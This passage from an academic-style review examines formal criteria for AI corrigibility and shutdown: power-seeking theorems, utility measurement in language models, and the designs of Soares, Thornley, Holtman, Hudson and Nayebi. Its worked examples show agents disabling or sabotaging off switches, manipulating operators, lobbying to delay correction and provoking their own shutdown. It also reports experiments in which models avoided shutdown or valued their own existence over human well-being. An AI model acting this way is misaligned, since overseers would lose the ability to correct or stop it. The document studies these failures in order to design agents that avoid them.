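The theorems are about optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this limit but expect their main conclusions to generalise. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) dropped the assumption of optimality and extended the results to any decision procedure that is retargetable, which roughly means that changing its settings can redirect it from one outcome to another. Many useful training methods are retargetable.

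Neither version shows which settings people will choose. The theorems count every shuffled reward function once, but an AI company doesn't pick its reward function by shuffling. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, calls this designer neutrality and argues that we learn at most that designers should exercise some judgement. Turner and colleagues had already agreed that designers try to specify good reward functions, but suggested that it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. That may well be right, but the theorems don't show it, because they don't measure how hard it is to find a reward function in the minority.

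Thorstad makes two further objections, which seem correct to me. First, the power in the theorems is an agent's ability to achieve its own goals, and an agent can keep its options open without taking control from humanity. He cites Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people could even close off options, for instance by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with. Second, training a system on a reward function doesn't guarantee that the system will pursue that reward, because the trained network may have learned to optimise something else, or nothing.

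The theorems are still useful to someone writing a criterion, because they show that assuming an agent is "optimal for a reward function on states" makes avoiding shutdown the default in many environments. To predict what a trained system will do, an author needs evidence about which features the system responds to.

### Testing language models for utilities

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for such evidence in language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and repeatedly asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. They asked each question in both orders and combined the answers into a probability. They then fitted a model in which the utility of each outcome x has a mean μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and

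P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and the variances add up to 1, for example, the model should choose x 84% of the time.

Larger models had more definite preferences and fewer cycles. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have value systems in a meaningful sense. They also report disturbing values, including cases where a model valued its own existence above human well-being.

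Unlike "it maximises some utility function", this finding could have been false. A model that answered at random would produce cycles in a quarter of triples (2 of the 8 possible patterns). With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 pairs and 2¹²⁴⁷⁵⁰ possible patterns of choice, but only about 2³⁷⁶⁷ of those patterns fit a strict ranking. A model could fail the test because Mazeika and colleagues fixed the descriptions in advance and each outcome appears in many different pairs. If "the parrot, having turned down the money" had counted as a separate outcome from "the parrot", no set of answers could have failed.

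Combining the two orders is also a decision about which differences count. A model that always picks the first option listed will appear indifferent between all the options, though someone else might call it incoherent because its choice depends on something irrelevant. The decision is reasonable, but it means the test can't count sensitivity to order as a violation of transitivity.

More importantly, a consistent ranking doesn't show whether the model acts on it. Low rates of cycles are good evidence that the model's answers reflect a single scale, and the wording of the question suggests that the scale is about what is desirable. But if we asked a model which of two cities has more people, its answers would also be transitive and get more consistent as models improved, and we wouldn't conclude that it wants cities to be large.

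Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this directly. They first repeated the measurement on seven models, using outcomes about religions, animal species, countries and policies, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. Then they asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. They told each model that if its work won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which was either high or low in that model's own ranking. Three other language models compared the pieces without knowing which outcome was attached to each.

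| Comparison | How often judges preferred the first | Model and task combinations with a clear effect |
|---|---|---|
| high-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 0 of 28 |
| request for special effort against no request | 76.8% | 25 of 28 |
| "world-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 10 of 28 |

The first row is consistent with chance, even though it comes from 8,400 pairs. The other rows show that the models could do better work and that the judges could detect it. The models also did worse when winning would fund something plainly harmful, and judges preferred their work only 40.5% of the time in that case. So the models did respond to the consequences in the prompt, at least when they were the kind that developers probably train models to avoid.

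This is strong evidence against reading the measured utilities as general motives, but they could still matter elsewhere. A model may not believe in the sponsor, and a preference could affect what a model recommends without affecting how hard it works. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues that found roughly this pattern. Models' preferences matched the advice they gave about donations and the requests they refused, but the effects on task performance were mixed or absent.

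*Incoherent Values?* (2026) uses a test that a ranking can fail even if it is transitive. For each of 146 outcomes, the language model Opus 4.6 wrote six variations, three that weakened whatever made the outcome worth choosing and three that strengthened it. GPT-5.5 then compared every pair of the seven versions, including the original, in both orders. There are 5,040 ways to rank seven versions, all of them transitive, but only one follows the intended order from weakest to strongest. A model that preferred saving ten lives to saving a hundred could pass a test for cycles but would fail this one. However, somebody has to decide beforehand which version is better, so the test also depends on a judgement about what is worth wanting.

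## Criteria for accepting shutdown and correction

A corrigibility criterion also depends on a prior judgement, because its author has to decide which ways of influencing an operator are acceptable. Soares and colleagues start from an informal description. A corrigible agent tolerates, and preferably helps, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It doesn't manipulate or deceive them, it repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them, and it builds new agents only if they are corrigible too. For the narrower problem of a shutdown button, they set five requirements for the agent's utility function U:

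1. U gives the agent an incentive to shut down if somebody presses the button.
2. U gives it no incentive to prevent a press.
3. U gives it no incentive to press the button itself or to cause a press in some other way.
4. U gives it an incentive to build sub-agents and successors only insofar as they obey shutdown commands as well.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximises U_N, the programmers' first and possibly flawed attempt to write down their goals.

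An agent that jams its button satisfies the first requirement, and one that presses the button immediately satisfies the first two. The requirements concern incentives, so watching the agent in one environment isn't enough to check them. The agent may leave its button alone only because jamming it takes too much effort in that environment.

### Rewarding end states, logs and actions

Suppose that in the off-switch example Done is worth 10 and Off is worth 0. If the reward depends only on the end state, Disable has an expected reward of 10, Press has 0, and Leave has 5. Changing the values can't make Leave's expected reward higher than both of the others, because it is always their average, which is why the corner test excluded Leave.

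The designer might therefore add a bonus of 6 for a blank log. This raises Leave to 11, above Disable, which stays at 10. But Distract, which usually ends in Done, also leaves the log blank, so it rises from 9.5 to 15.5. The table compares this with two other attempts.

| Action | Done 10, Off 0 | Done 10, Off 0, and 6 for a blank log | Done 0, Off 10, and 6 for a blank log | Done 10, Off 0, and 6 for choosing Leave |
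|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | 5 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Distract | 9.5 | 15.5 | 6.5 | 9.5 |
| Disable | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Press | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

A larger bonus for a blank log doesn't help, since it raises the values of Leave and Distract equally. The difference between them depends only on x, the reward for Off with a blank log, and y, the reward for Done with a blank log. Leave is worth 0.5x + 0.5y and Distract is worth 0.05x + 0.95y, so Leave is ahead by 0.45(x − y). Leave beats Distract only if x is greater than y, which means the agent must prefer Off to Done when the log is blank.

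*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) has a similar example, in which an AI gets nothing if it stops. Its best choice is to ignore requests to stop or, if the designers make that impossible, to sabotage the shutdown mechanism.

The third set of rewards in the table does make Leave best, by giving the agent a preference for Off. But if Provoke is also available, the agent will use it to bring about its own shutdown, which violates the third requirement. Provoke, the action from an earlier section that annoys the operator into pressing with probability 0.9 and leaves the log blank, is worth 0.9 × 10 + 6 = 15. If x and y are equal, Leave and Distract tie, so the agent has no reason to prefer either.

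Some people would accept a preference for Off. Goldstein (2024), in *Shutdown seeking AI*, defends building agents whose goal is their own shutdown, partly because shutdown is easier to define than most goals. Such an agent would also act as a tripwire, because if it found a way to escape human control, it would shut down instead of harming people. Soares and colleagues describe the danger that an agent that can't reach its own button might do harm on purpose so that its programmers press it.

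In the last column, the agent gets a bonus for the action Leave itself. This produces the intended result, but only while the bonus is more than half the difference between Done and Off. If the job becomes worth 20, Leave is worth 16 and Disable 20, so the agent disables the button again.

The designer has also classified every action by hand. That is easy with four actions, but an agent that writes emails can send countless different ones without touching the button, and somebody has to decide whether each one informs or distracts the operator. The highest-priority objective in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* relies on the same kind of classification. It gives +1 for waiting for the human and −1 for disabling the switch or shutting down unasked.

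This is the kind of reward that TurnTrout called hacky. A commenter on the same post replied that designers may need such prohibitions, because corrigibility is a preference about an agent's methods, not about the states it ends up in. Both are right, because a reward has to depend on methods to separate Leave from Distract in the intended way, but it is then only as good as the designer's classification of those methods.

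### Balancing shutdown against the job

The second and third requirements together suggest that the agent should be indifferent to whether anyone presses the button. Soares and colleagues examine a utility function that follows U_N if nobody presses it and assigns a fixed utility c to shutting down after a press. They prove that when c is low enough, the agent will choose an action that makes a press less likely over a default action that scores better under U_N. A second theorem shows that if c is too high, the agent will sacrifice some utility under U_N to make a press more likely.

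Suppose that in the off-switch example any interference with the button lowers the value of the finished job from 10 to 9. Leave is then worth 5 + c/2, Disable 9, Distract 8.55 + c/20 and Press c. Leave is uniquely optimal exactly when c is between 8 and 10. If interference lowers the value of the job by only 0.1, c must be between 9.8 and 10, and if interference does not lower it at all, no value of c makes Leave uniquely optimal. A designer who sets c to 9 therefore gets a safe agent in the first environment but not in the second.

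A value of c that works at first can also stop working. If the agent with c = 9 learns that the job's value has risen to 20 without interference and 19 with it, Leave is worth 14.5 and Disable is worth 19, so the agent prefers Disable.

Soares and colleagues therefore examine a variation on a technique by one of them, Stuart Armstrong, which adjusts the payment automatically. Let U_S be a utility function that rewards shutting down properly. After a press, the agent receives U_S plus a correction that depends on its earlier action a:

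f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a].

The correction makes a press and no press equally valuable to the agent, so each action a is worth E[U_N | no press, a]. They prove that this agent shuts down after a press and won't give up any utility to change the chance of one. In the off-switch example where interference reduces utility, Leave is worth 10 while Disable and Distract are worth 9. The formula is undefined for Press, because that action leaves no chance of the button staying unpressed.

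This agent plans as if the button will never be pressed. Soares and colleagues imagine such an agent that gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Watching the coin is worth 5, but the agent can also build a small arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. Because the agent assumes the button won't be pressed, it treats heads as certain once it has the arm, so building the arm is worth 10. It therefore builds the arm, which breaks the third requirement. An agent that can't reach its button might instead commit to doing something destructive after bad luck, to make its programmers press it.

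The fourth requirement fails as well. Suppose the agent writes software to control heavy machinery on a building site. It won't accept even the slightest inconvenience to ensure that the machinery stops after the shutdown button is pressed, however large a penalty U_S assigns to machinery that keeps running, because the correction cancels that penalty.

Soares and colleagues trace this failure to a tension between the fourth and fifth requirements. An agent that maximises U_N until somebody presses the button will not use any resources to stay correctable, but an agent that puts preserving its shutdown behaviour above everything else might use its resources to check repeatedly that it can still shut down. The five requirements don't specify how much the agent should devote to this, so two people could accept them all and still disagree about whether an agent meets them. They would also have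 to agree on what counts as shutting down, which is hard when stopping machinery suddenly could injure people nearby.

Balancing isn't possible in every setting. In the impossibility theorem from *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, mentioned in the first section, the reward after shutdown is fixed at zero, and the agent has an action that permanently replaces its later rewards with a constant more than twice the largest ordinary reward. Extra features can't make tampering less attractive by changing the rewards that follow it, because the constant doesn't depend on any of them.

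### Accepting a new policy

TurnTrout studies a kind of correction other than shutdown, in which humans replace the agent's policy with a new one. The agent starts at location B and can move between A, B and C for ten steps, with a reward only at the end. At the first step it can disable correction and then move freely. If it doesn't disable correction, the humans install a policy that takes it to A.

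The agent is weakly corrigible to the new policy if at least one of its optimal policies doesn't disable correction, and strictly corrigible if none of them disable it. Which kind of corrigibility is possible depends on whether the reward can differ between an agent that accepted correction and one that disabled it.

If the reward depends only on the final location, the agent can never be strictly corrigible, because it can always disable correction, walk to A by itself and get the same reward. It is weakly corrigible if no location has a higher reward than A. If the three rewards are all different, A has the highest reward in a third of the ways to assign them to the locations.

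If the reward also depends on whether the agent accepted correction, there are four possible endings: at A after correction, or at A, B or C after disabling correction. The agent is strictly corrigible if ending at A after correction has the highest reward, which happens in a quarter of the assignments. With a hundred locations, the fractions fall to 1/100 and 1/101. So in larger environments, an agent with a randomly assigned reward is less likely to accept a given correction. As in the power-seeking theorems, these fractions count reward functions and don't show which ones a designer would choose.

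TurnTrout later added that an agent strictly corrigible towards A already wanted to end up at A, so the correction contributes little. People want corrigible agents because they expect to change their minds, so the agent should accept correction towards whichever of A, B or C they choose.

If reward depends only on the final location, weak corrigibility towards A requires A's reward to be at least as high as those of B and C. Weak corrigibility towards B and C requires each of their rewards to be at least as high as the other two, so all three must be equal. Many reward functions fail the criterion "weakly corrigible to every new policy", so it isn't vacuous here. But those that pass make every policy optimal and give the agent no reason to choose one over another.

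Letting the reward depend on correction removes the contradiction. For example, the reward could be 2 at any location after correction and 1 at any location after disabling correction. The agent then strictly prefers to accept all three corrections. Few reward functions have this property, since all three corrected endings must rank above the other three, which happens in 1 of every 20 orderings. But if the humans had no plans to correct the agent and it could manipulate them into doing so, an agent that values corrected endings above all others would manipulate them, which is the same problem as with Provoke.

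| The final reward may depend on | Correction towards A | Correction towards A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| location | weak at best, in 1/3 of assignments | weak at best, and only with a constant reward |
| location and whether the agent accepted correction | strict in 1/4 of assignments | strict is possible, but the agent may seek correction |

A commenter proposed adding a third kind of ending, in which nobody corrected the agent but it left correction possible. If this ending is worth as much as a corrected one, and both are worth more than one where the agent disabled correction, the agent has no incentive to manipulate anybody. TurnTrout answered that it has no incentive against manipulation either, so manipulation remains one of its optimal policies. In another example from the discussion, a human is about to change their mind without any help, but the agent can also change it for them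 and then erase the memory. Both cases end in the same state, so any reward on final states is the same for both.

TurnTrout's proof covers rewards on the final state. TurnTrout says that adding the final action doesn't help, but that a reward summed over all ten steps could penalise disabling correction whenever it happens, which is the hacky prohibition again. The reward could also depend on how the environment works. For example, attainable utility preservation penalises an agent for changing its ability to achieve various goals, compared with doing nothing. If an idle agent would be off and unable to do anything, avoiding shutdown changes its abilities a great deal and incurs a large penalty. TurnTrout finds that this works in a narrow range of situations and doesn't consider it a solution.

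In a note added to the post in 2023, TurnTrout still endorsed its technical claims but called them "practically irrelevant to alignment". TurnTrout objected that the post treats reward functions as goals, whereas in training they usually determine how the network gets updated. This limits what we can infer about trained systems from the fractions. The objection doesn't affect the point about criteria, because an author who writes "optimal for a reward on final states" makes the same assumptions as the theorem.

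### Thornley's theorems

The results so far concern agents that maximise a reward or utility function. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves a similar result from weaker conditions. His agent has three actions. Leave gives some chance of a press, Prevent gives a lower chance and Cause gives a higher one. The actions affect nothing else about what happens later. He assumes six things about the agent:

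- **Option Set Independence:** its preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is available.
- **Backward Induction:** it predicts what it would do at the next step and uses the prediction to evaluate its present actions.
- **Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation:** it is indifferent between histories that differ only in what it did to the button.
- **Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries:** it doesn't care if probability moves between prospects that it considers equally good.
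- **Transitivity:** if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Better Chances:** it prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X, with Y otherwise, to a lower one.

The first theorem is that such an agent will reliably choose Prevent if it prefers the button unpressed and Cause if it prefers it pressed.

The third condition matters most for the choice of features. In the off-switch example, it makes Done equally good whether the agent got there by Leave, Distract or Disable. Each action then amounts to a chance of Off and a chance of Done. If the agent prefers Done, Better Chances implies that it prefers Disable, which makes Done certain. As with rewards on end states, the agent therefore can't prefer Leave to both other actions.

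Without this condition, the conclusion no longer follows. The agent that gets 10 for Done and 6 for choosing Leave satisfies the other five conditions and prefers Done to Off, yet leaves the button alone. We could reward any of the other actions by name in the same way, so the five remaining conditions rule out none of the four actions.

Thornley argues that developers couldn't be confident of having trained a general and strong enough aversion to manipulating the button, though he doesn't claim that rational agents must be indifferent to manipulating it. Developers could penalise an agent whenever it blocks the button, but it might still use misleading arguments, threats or a decoy button, or create copies of itself that ignore the real one. If they train against each of these, the agent may learn a list of forbidden tricks instead of a general aversion, and Thornley thought nobody understood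 AI systems well enough to tell the difference. A general aversion might also be too weak if the agent found an unusually good opportunity, as happened above when the job's value rose to 20.

This is a good reason not to rely on training alone, but it depends on what developers can verify. A better understanding of trained systems could weaken this reason without affecting the theorem.

An agent could avoid the first theorem's conclusion by having no preference about the button. Thornley's second theorem shows that this is hard for an agent that has complete preferences and satisfies Option Set Independence and Transitivity. Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts, and it prefers more facts to fewer whenever two histories have the same length. A short history and a long history can each contain from 0 to 5 facts, which gives 36 pairs. The agent can lack a preference between the short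 and the long history in at most 6 of these pairs, because if it liked one short history exactly as much as two different long ones, it would have to like those two equally. If the number of facts can range from 0 to 100, it can lack a preference in at most 101 of 10,201 pairs, or about 1%.

According to the third theorem, the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up to delay shutdown. Suppose the fact-finder would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, and gains nothing from an extra day without discoveries. It then prefers "0 facts today, 101 tomorrow, then shutdown" to "50 facts today, then shutdown", so it would give up today's 50 facts to stay on for another day. Most useful work requires patience, so we can't count on an agent to leave the shutdown button alone just because interfering with it would set back the agent's work.

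Thornley uses the theorems to guide design, since a safe agent must break at least one of their conditions. In his first survey, he found no condition that a useful agent could clearly break in a way that would keep it safe. He was already exploring agents with incomplete preferences, and his later designs build on that idea.

*The Law of Stop* (2026) draws a stronger conclusion from the corrigibility results, that a stop can't be assured from inside the agent. It therefore recommends that regulators rely on permissions and external controls that work without the agent's cooperation. External controls may well be wise, but the theorems don't establish the premise. They show that agents with certain preferences will interfere with the shutdown button, but leave open whether developers can build and verify agents with different preferences.

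### Preferences that depend on a request

Thorstad argues that Thornley's theorem leaves out the most important event, a human asking the agent to shut down. His example is a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when told to. The dog prefers eating the thing to not eating it, but prefers dropping it after hearing the command. Thorstad calls the first an unconditional preference and the second a conditional one, and says the theorem concerns only the first kind. He adds a step to the model so that a human may ask the agent to shut down before it decides what to do about the button.

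A request can change the agent's beliefs. Suppose that finishing the job is worth 10, being off is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −1,000. If the agent thinks carrying on has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, carrying on is worth 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 1,000 = 8.99. If a request raises its estimate to 5%, carrying on is worth −40.5, and the agent would rather be off. It can still satisfy all six of Thornley's conditions, in which case the theorem predicts that it will press the button itself.

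That breaks the third requirement in the list by Soares and colleagues, but Thorstad has dropped that requirement. He sees nothing obviously wrong with an agent that encourages its own shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe. His version of the problem covers only such cases. It requires agents to shut down on request in those cases, not to try to prevent the request, and otherwise to pursue their goals competently.

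The argument from beliefs works only if the agent treats the request as evidence about something it cares about. If the request raises the estimate only to 0.2%, carrying on is still worth 7.98, so the agent disables the button. In Soares and colleagues' example of how learning from people can go wrong, programmers tell an agent to maximise everyone's internal satisfaction and assume they can correct it by expressing dissatisfaction. The agent investigates whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and resists when the programmers try to stop it from drugging everyone.

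Second, Thorstad argues that a request also changes the history. An agent that cares about human preferences may be indifferent about how it treats the button when nobody has asked it for anything, but object to disabling the button after a request. It then violates Thornley's third condition, so the theorem no longer applies. Thorstad accepts that agents won't always do what we want. But he says that anyone who relies on the theorem has to argue for a much stronger assumption, that agents care so little about people that they would cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

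In an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, thirteen language models solved maths problems and learned partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three of them, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the prompt told them to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that this instruction took priority over all others reduced its rate to 2%. Researchers at DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining how to comply.

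These results fit Thorstad's distinction, since the same models behaved very differently once they had a clear request. But the results come from a single kind of task with nothing serious at stake, and Grok 4's response depended heavily on the wording, so they don't show that a model with a strong reason to continue would respect such a request.

Thorstad's two points also require different feature sets. Suppose the agent in the off-switch example either hears a request or doesn't before it acts, and the request tells it nothing about the consequences of its actions. It has 16 deterministic policies, one for each way of choosing an action in the two situations. If the reward depends only on the end state, 2 of them can be uniquely optimal. Adding the request to the feature set raises this to 4, including "Press if asked, Disable otherwise", but none of them includes Leave. An agent that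 also cares about what it does to the button after a request needs the action in the feature set too, and then all 16 can be uniquely optimal.

Thorstad avoids triviality by assuming that the agent cares about human preferences. This assumption about the agent's goals favours obeying requests over dodging them, but a formal criterion would have to define what caring about those preferences means. For example, it would have to specify whether an agent respects a request if it first talks the operator into withdrawing that request.

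Thornley agrees that one can make any agent satisfy the axioms of expected utility by describing the objects of its preferences in more detail. As with the fruit trader, we must therefore specify what the agent's preferences are about before we can use the axioms to predict its behavior. He adds that richer preferences may be harder to train into an agent reliably.

For shutdown, he thinks we should ensure that the agent won't accept a penalty to influence when it shuts down. Whether it would is a question about behaviour, so redescribing the agent's preferences doesn't change the answer. We can test this in the off-switch example by adding a small penalty to Distract and checking whether the agent still chooses it.

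## Judging designs that are proved corrigible

A proof that a design is corrigible can succeed because the design avoids behaviour that a demanding definition excludes. It can also succeed because the designer wrote the approved action into the reward, in which case the proof shows only that the agent maximises its reward. To tell which has happened, we need to know what the reward depends on and whether the proof relies on an undefined term.

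### Utility indifference

The oldest of these designs is utility indifference, which Armstrong proposed in 2010. It is the automatic payment from the previous section, and Soares and colleagues adapted it to shutdown. The reward isn't defined in terms of Leave, so the design doesn't stipulate the answer. But the agent avoids interfering only because interference reduces its reward. If jamming the button raised the job's value from 10 to 11, the agent would jam it.

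Whether a design works also depends on how it calculates the agent's compensation for being shut down. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a naive version, in which the agent gets the reward it expected once it had reached the state with the button. That agent may still gain by avoiding that state. The paper suggests giving the agent the reward it would have expected if it had avoided shutdown altogether. *Utility indifference* describes a version that adds the value of the best result available under the normal goal and subtracts the value of the best available under the shutdown goal. It reports an argument by Yudkowsky and Fallenstein that this version is flawed, and advises suspicion of any formula that puts a minus sign in front of a utility function.

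Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, give an example of a reward that depends on an event the agent can influence. A robot hands out over-18 wristbands at a concert and later serves drinks. It gains 1 for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without. It also loses 1 if it asks for ID. If it doesn't ask, a human checks its decision 1% of the time, and the robot loses 1 if the decision was wrong. Half the visitors are adults, and the robot can tell correctly from a visitor's looks whether they are an adult two thirds of the time. When a visitor looks too young, the robot's average reward is 0 if it refuses them a wristband and 0.99 if it gives them one, so it gives everyone a wristband.

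One remedy is to replace "has a wristband" with "would have a wristband if the robot had checked everyone's ID". This depends only on the visitor's age, which the robot can't influence, so the robot goes back to serving people it believes are adults. Armstrong and O'Rourke call such an event unriggable, meaning that its expected probability is the same under every policy.

These designs use rewards that can depend on the whole history, a class that contains a lookup reward for every policy. The restriction on the agent comes from the recipe for building the reward, which requires a default policy and a model of the world that can predict what the default would have led to. In the off-switch example, the obvious default is Leave. The designer therefore still names the approved action, but only to define the event, not to reward the agent for choosing it.

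### Holtman's car factory

In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2020) simulated an agent that runs a car factory for 25 steps. Each petrol car earns 2 before people press a "stop petrol cars" button and −2 afterwards, while an electric car always earns 1. In each step, the agent can build ten cars, or build nine petrol cars and use the remaining capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press. Without lobbying, people press the button after step 6. The agent predicts the future perfectly, so its mistakes can't come from poor learning.

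The uncorrected agent obeys the button but lobbies to delay the press whenever it can. If one round of lobbying delays the press by 1.5 steps or more, the press never happens. Holtman first tried to balance the rewards by hand. Lobbying stopped when an electric car built after the press was worth 2. When the car was worth 1.5, the agent lobbied for a later press, and when it was worth 2.5, for an earlier one.

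His correction makes this calculation automatically when somebody presses the button. The agent gets a single payment of

V(normal goal) − V(goal after the press),

where V is the discounted reward it can expect from that moment on. In a factory that never closes, with each step counting 0.9 times as much as the one before, petrol production is worth 20 / (1 − 0.9) = 200 and electric production 100. The payment is therefore 100, which makes up the whole loss. In the simulations, the corrected agent built petrol cars for six steps and then switched to electric ones, however effective lobbying was.

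Holtman proves that the agent acts exactly like one with the normal goal before a button press and like one with the new goal afterwards. The proof assumes that these agents always preserve their own reward functions and that the rest of the world reacts the same way to all of them. In his model, the reward depends on the state of the world, which includes a complete record of the past and the agent's own reward function. He attributes part of the failure that Soares and colleagues found to their model, which places the reward function outside the world, where nothing can damage it, so the agent has no reason to protect it.

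The theorem doesn't rule out some odd behaviour. The agent plans as if the press will never come, so it spends the last step before the press on a petrol assembly line that it will never use. It also won't give up one car to protect the equipment it needs for making electric cars. Holtman fixes the second problem with a large penalty that applies whenever the equipment could no longer earn a minimum reward after a press. And if pressing or disabling the button raises output by even 1%, the agent does so. Holtman proposes making tampering take a lot of resources, for example by having the agent stop unless it keeps receiving signed messages from a control centre.

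Sub-agents are harder to handle because one that builds only petrol engines produces no petrol cars, so nothing in the reward requires it to have a stop function. A penalty would have to define "sub-agent originally created by the agent" and "stopped". Holtman gives the example of a hobby club, subsidised by the agent, where people build engines for fun. The agent can stop the subsidy, but it is unclear whether it should disband the club. He expects advanced agents to want control over their sub-agents anyway, and he relies on this prediction, which is not part of the proof, for the fourth of Soares and colleagues' requirements.

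So the design does exclude lobbying, at least when lobbying uses up resources. Holtman also says that a later paper of his contains an agent that satisfies every requirement on the list but is still less corrigible than we would like.

### The corrigibility transformation

Rubi Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* takes an existing goal and builds a version under which the agent accepts updates, such as a new goal or a shutdown. The construction starts from the action value Q(s, a), the total discounted reward the agent expects under the original goal if it takes action a in state s.

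The agent first becomes myopic. It cares only about its next reward, and that reward is Q(s, a). This alone changes nothing about its behaviour, because an action that blocks an update still has a high action value. Hudson then gives the agent a free choice, with every action, to accept or reject any update that arrives. Paying to block updates is now pointless, because rejecting them costs nothing. Next, the agent gets the value of rejecting whichever choice it makes, so it no longer cares whether it accepts. A small bonus δ for accepting breaks the tie. The finished reward is

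R(s, a, accept) = Q(s, a, reject) + δ

R(s, a, reject) = Q(s, a, reject).

In the off-switch example, suppose the job is worth 10, or 9 after interference, Off is worth 0 and δ is 0.5.

| Choice | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Leave and reject | 10 | 10 |
| Leave and accept | 5 | 10.5 |
| Distract and reject | 9 | 9 |
| Distract and accept | 8.55 | 9.5 |
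| Disable and reject | 9 | 9 |
| Disable and accept | 9 | 9.5 |

The transformed agent leaves the button alone and accepts a press. It also has no reason to choose Provoke, because it gets the bonus for being willing to accept an update, whether or not one arrives.

Hudson proves that the transformed goal is corrigible and that, until a proper update signal arrives, an agent pursuing it does as well on the original goal as an agent pursuing that goal directly. The second result assumes that an agent's goal doesn't affect how the world responds to the agent. A goal counts as corrigible if making proper signals fail to change it, in any group of states, would leave the set of optimal actions in every state the same. The original goal fails this test in an agent that can't reject updates, because the best action is Disable when the button works and Leave when it doesn't.

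The definition rules out some goals but no behaviour. For example, a myopic agent could have a lookup reward of 1 for "Disable and reject" and 0 for everything else. Its best action doesn't depend on what any signal does, so its goal is corrigible by the definition, even though it disables the button every time. A lookup reward like this can make any deterministic policy optimal under a goal that meets the definition. The substance of Hudson's result therefore comes from the construction, which ties the new reward to what the original goal would favour if rejection carried no penalty. The bonus explicitly rewards "accept" as the response to an update, but no part of the reward explicitly refers to Leave.

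The construction also depends on which updates count as "proper", and Hudson lets the designer choose these freely. Suppose there is also a 0.2 probability that the operator cuts the power, and power cuts don't count as proper. The agent can't reject a power cut, so "Leave and reject" is now worth only 8. If the agent can sabotage the power switch and still finish a job worth 9, the transformed agent will sabotage it. For proper channels, Hudson notes that blocking a signal must involve some loss for the agent, since the transformation gives it no reason to avoid interference that involves none. The theorem also covers only goals that don't include their own survival.

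To handle successors, Hudson first assumes a known list of actions that create agents without corrigible goals, and penalises every action on it. The penalty has to outweigh whatever the agent could gain from those actions. But Hudson acknowledges that the larger the gain, the more the agent will give up to find an unlisted action with the same effect. Each agent can also reject updates to all its descendants without penalty, so it loses nothing by making them correctable.

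Hudson tested the transformation in two small grid worlds. In one, an agent had to cross two tiles to reach a goal worth 32, and each tile had a 90% chance of shutting it down. One tile sent proper signals and the other improper ones, and the agent could disable either by pushing a button. Hudson trained each kind of agent 64 times. When the improper tile was already off, the results were:

| Agent | Accepted shutdown | Disabled the proper tile | Reached the goal |
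|---|---|---|---|
| standard | 7.8% | 0% | 89.1% |
| standard, with 2 for accepting shutdown | 7.8% | 0% | 87.5% |
| standard, with 128 for accepting shutdown | 9.4% | 0% | 89.1% |
| unable to reject shutdown | 1.6% | 79.7% | 70.3% |
| transformed | 92.2% | 0% | 7.8% |

The agent that couldn't reject shutdown usually disabled the tile instead, which is the behaviour that free rejection is meant to prevent. The third row is harder to interpret. That agent gets 128 for shutting down and 32 for reaching the goal, so it should accept shutdown. It didn't, which shows that it hadn't learned its own reward. All the agents had started with training that favoured rejection. The transformed agent got its bonus at every step, whereas this agent got the 128 only when a shutdown happened, so the table partly compares how easy the two rewards are to learn.

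In the other experiment, agents picked fruit, and an agent that picked unripe fruit under supervision had a 0.9 probability of being sent an update that would make it pick only ripe fruit. Where fruit was plentiful, the transformed agent accepted an update in 97.7% of episodes and the standard agent in 5.1%. A reward of 64 for accepting updates raised the standard agent's figure to 96.4%, but this approach did worse than the transformed agent where fruit was scarcer. The agent that couldn't reject updates mostly avoided supervised fruit, picking 0.33 pieces per episode compared with the standard agent's 7.82.

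These results show that small networks can learn the transformed reward. Hudson agrees that language models are the next test, and adds that accepting updates doesn't help if nobody knows what the update should be.

### Nayebi's ranked utility heads

The design in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, by Aran Nayebi, uses five separate utility functions, which he calls heads. Each has a weight, and the weights are far enough apart that a lower head can't outvote a higher one. The heads, from highest to lowest, are:

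| Head | What it measures in the theorem | Proposed measure for a language model |
|---|---|---|
| deference | +1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting or shutting down unasked | probability of a token that stops the model |
| switch access | any change in whether the off switch works | the model's estimated causal influence on the switch |
| truthfulness | +1 if every message is true, otherwise −1 | checks against retrieved facts |
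| low impact | average change in a set of auxiliary goals | distances between internal representations |
| task | value of the job | an ordinary reward learned from human feedback |

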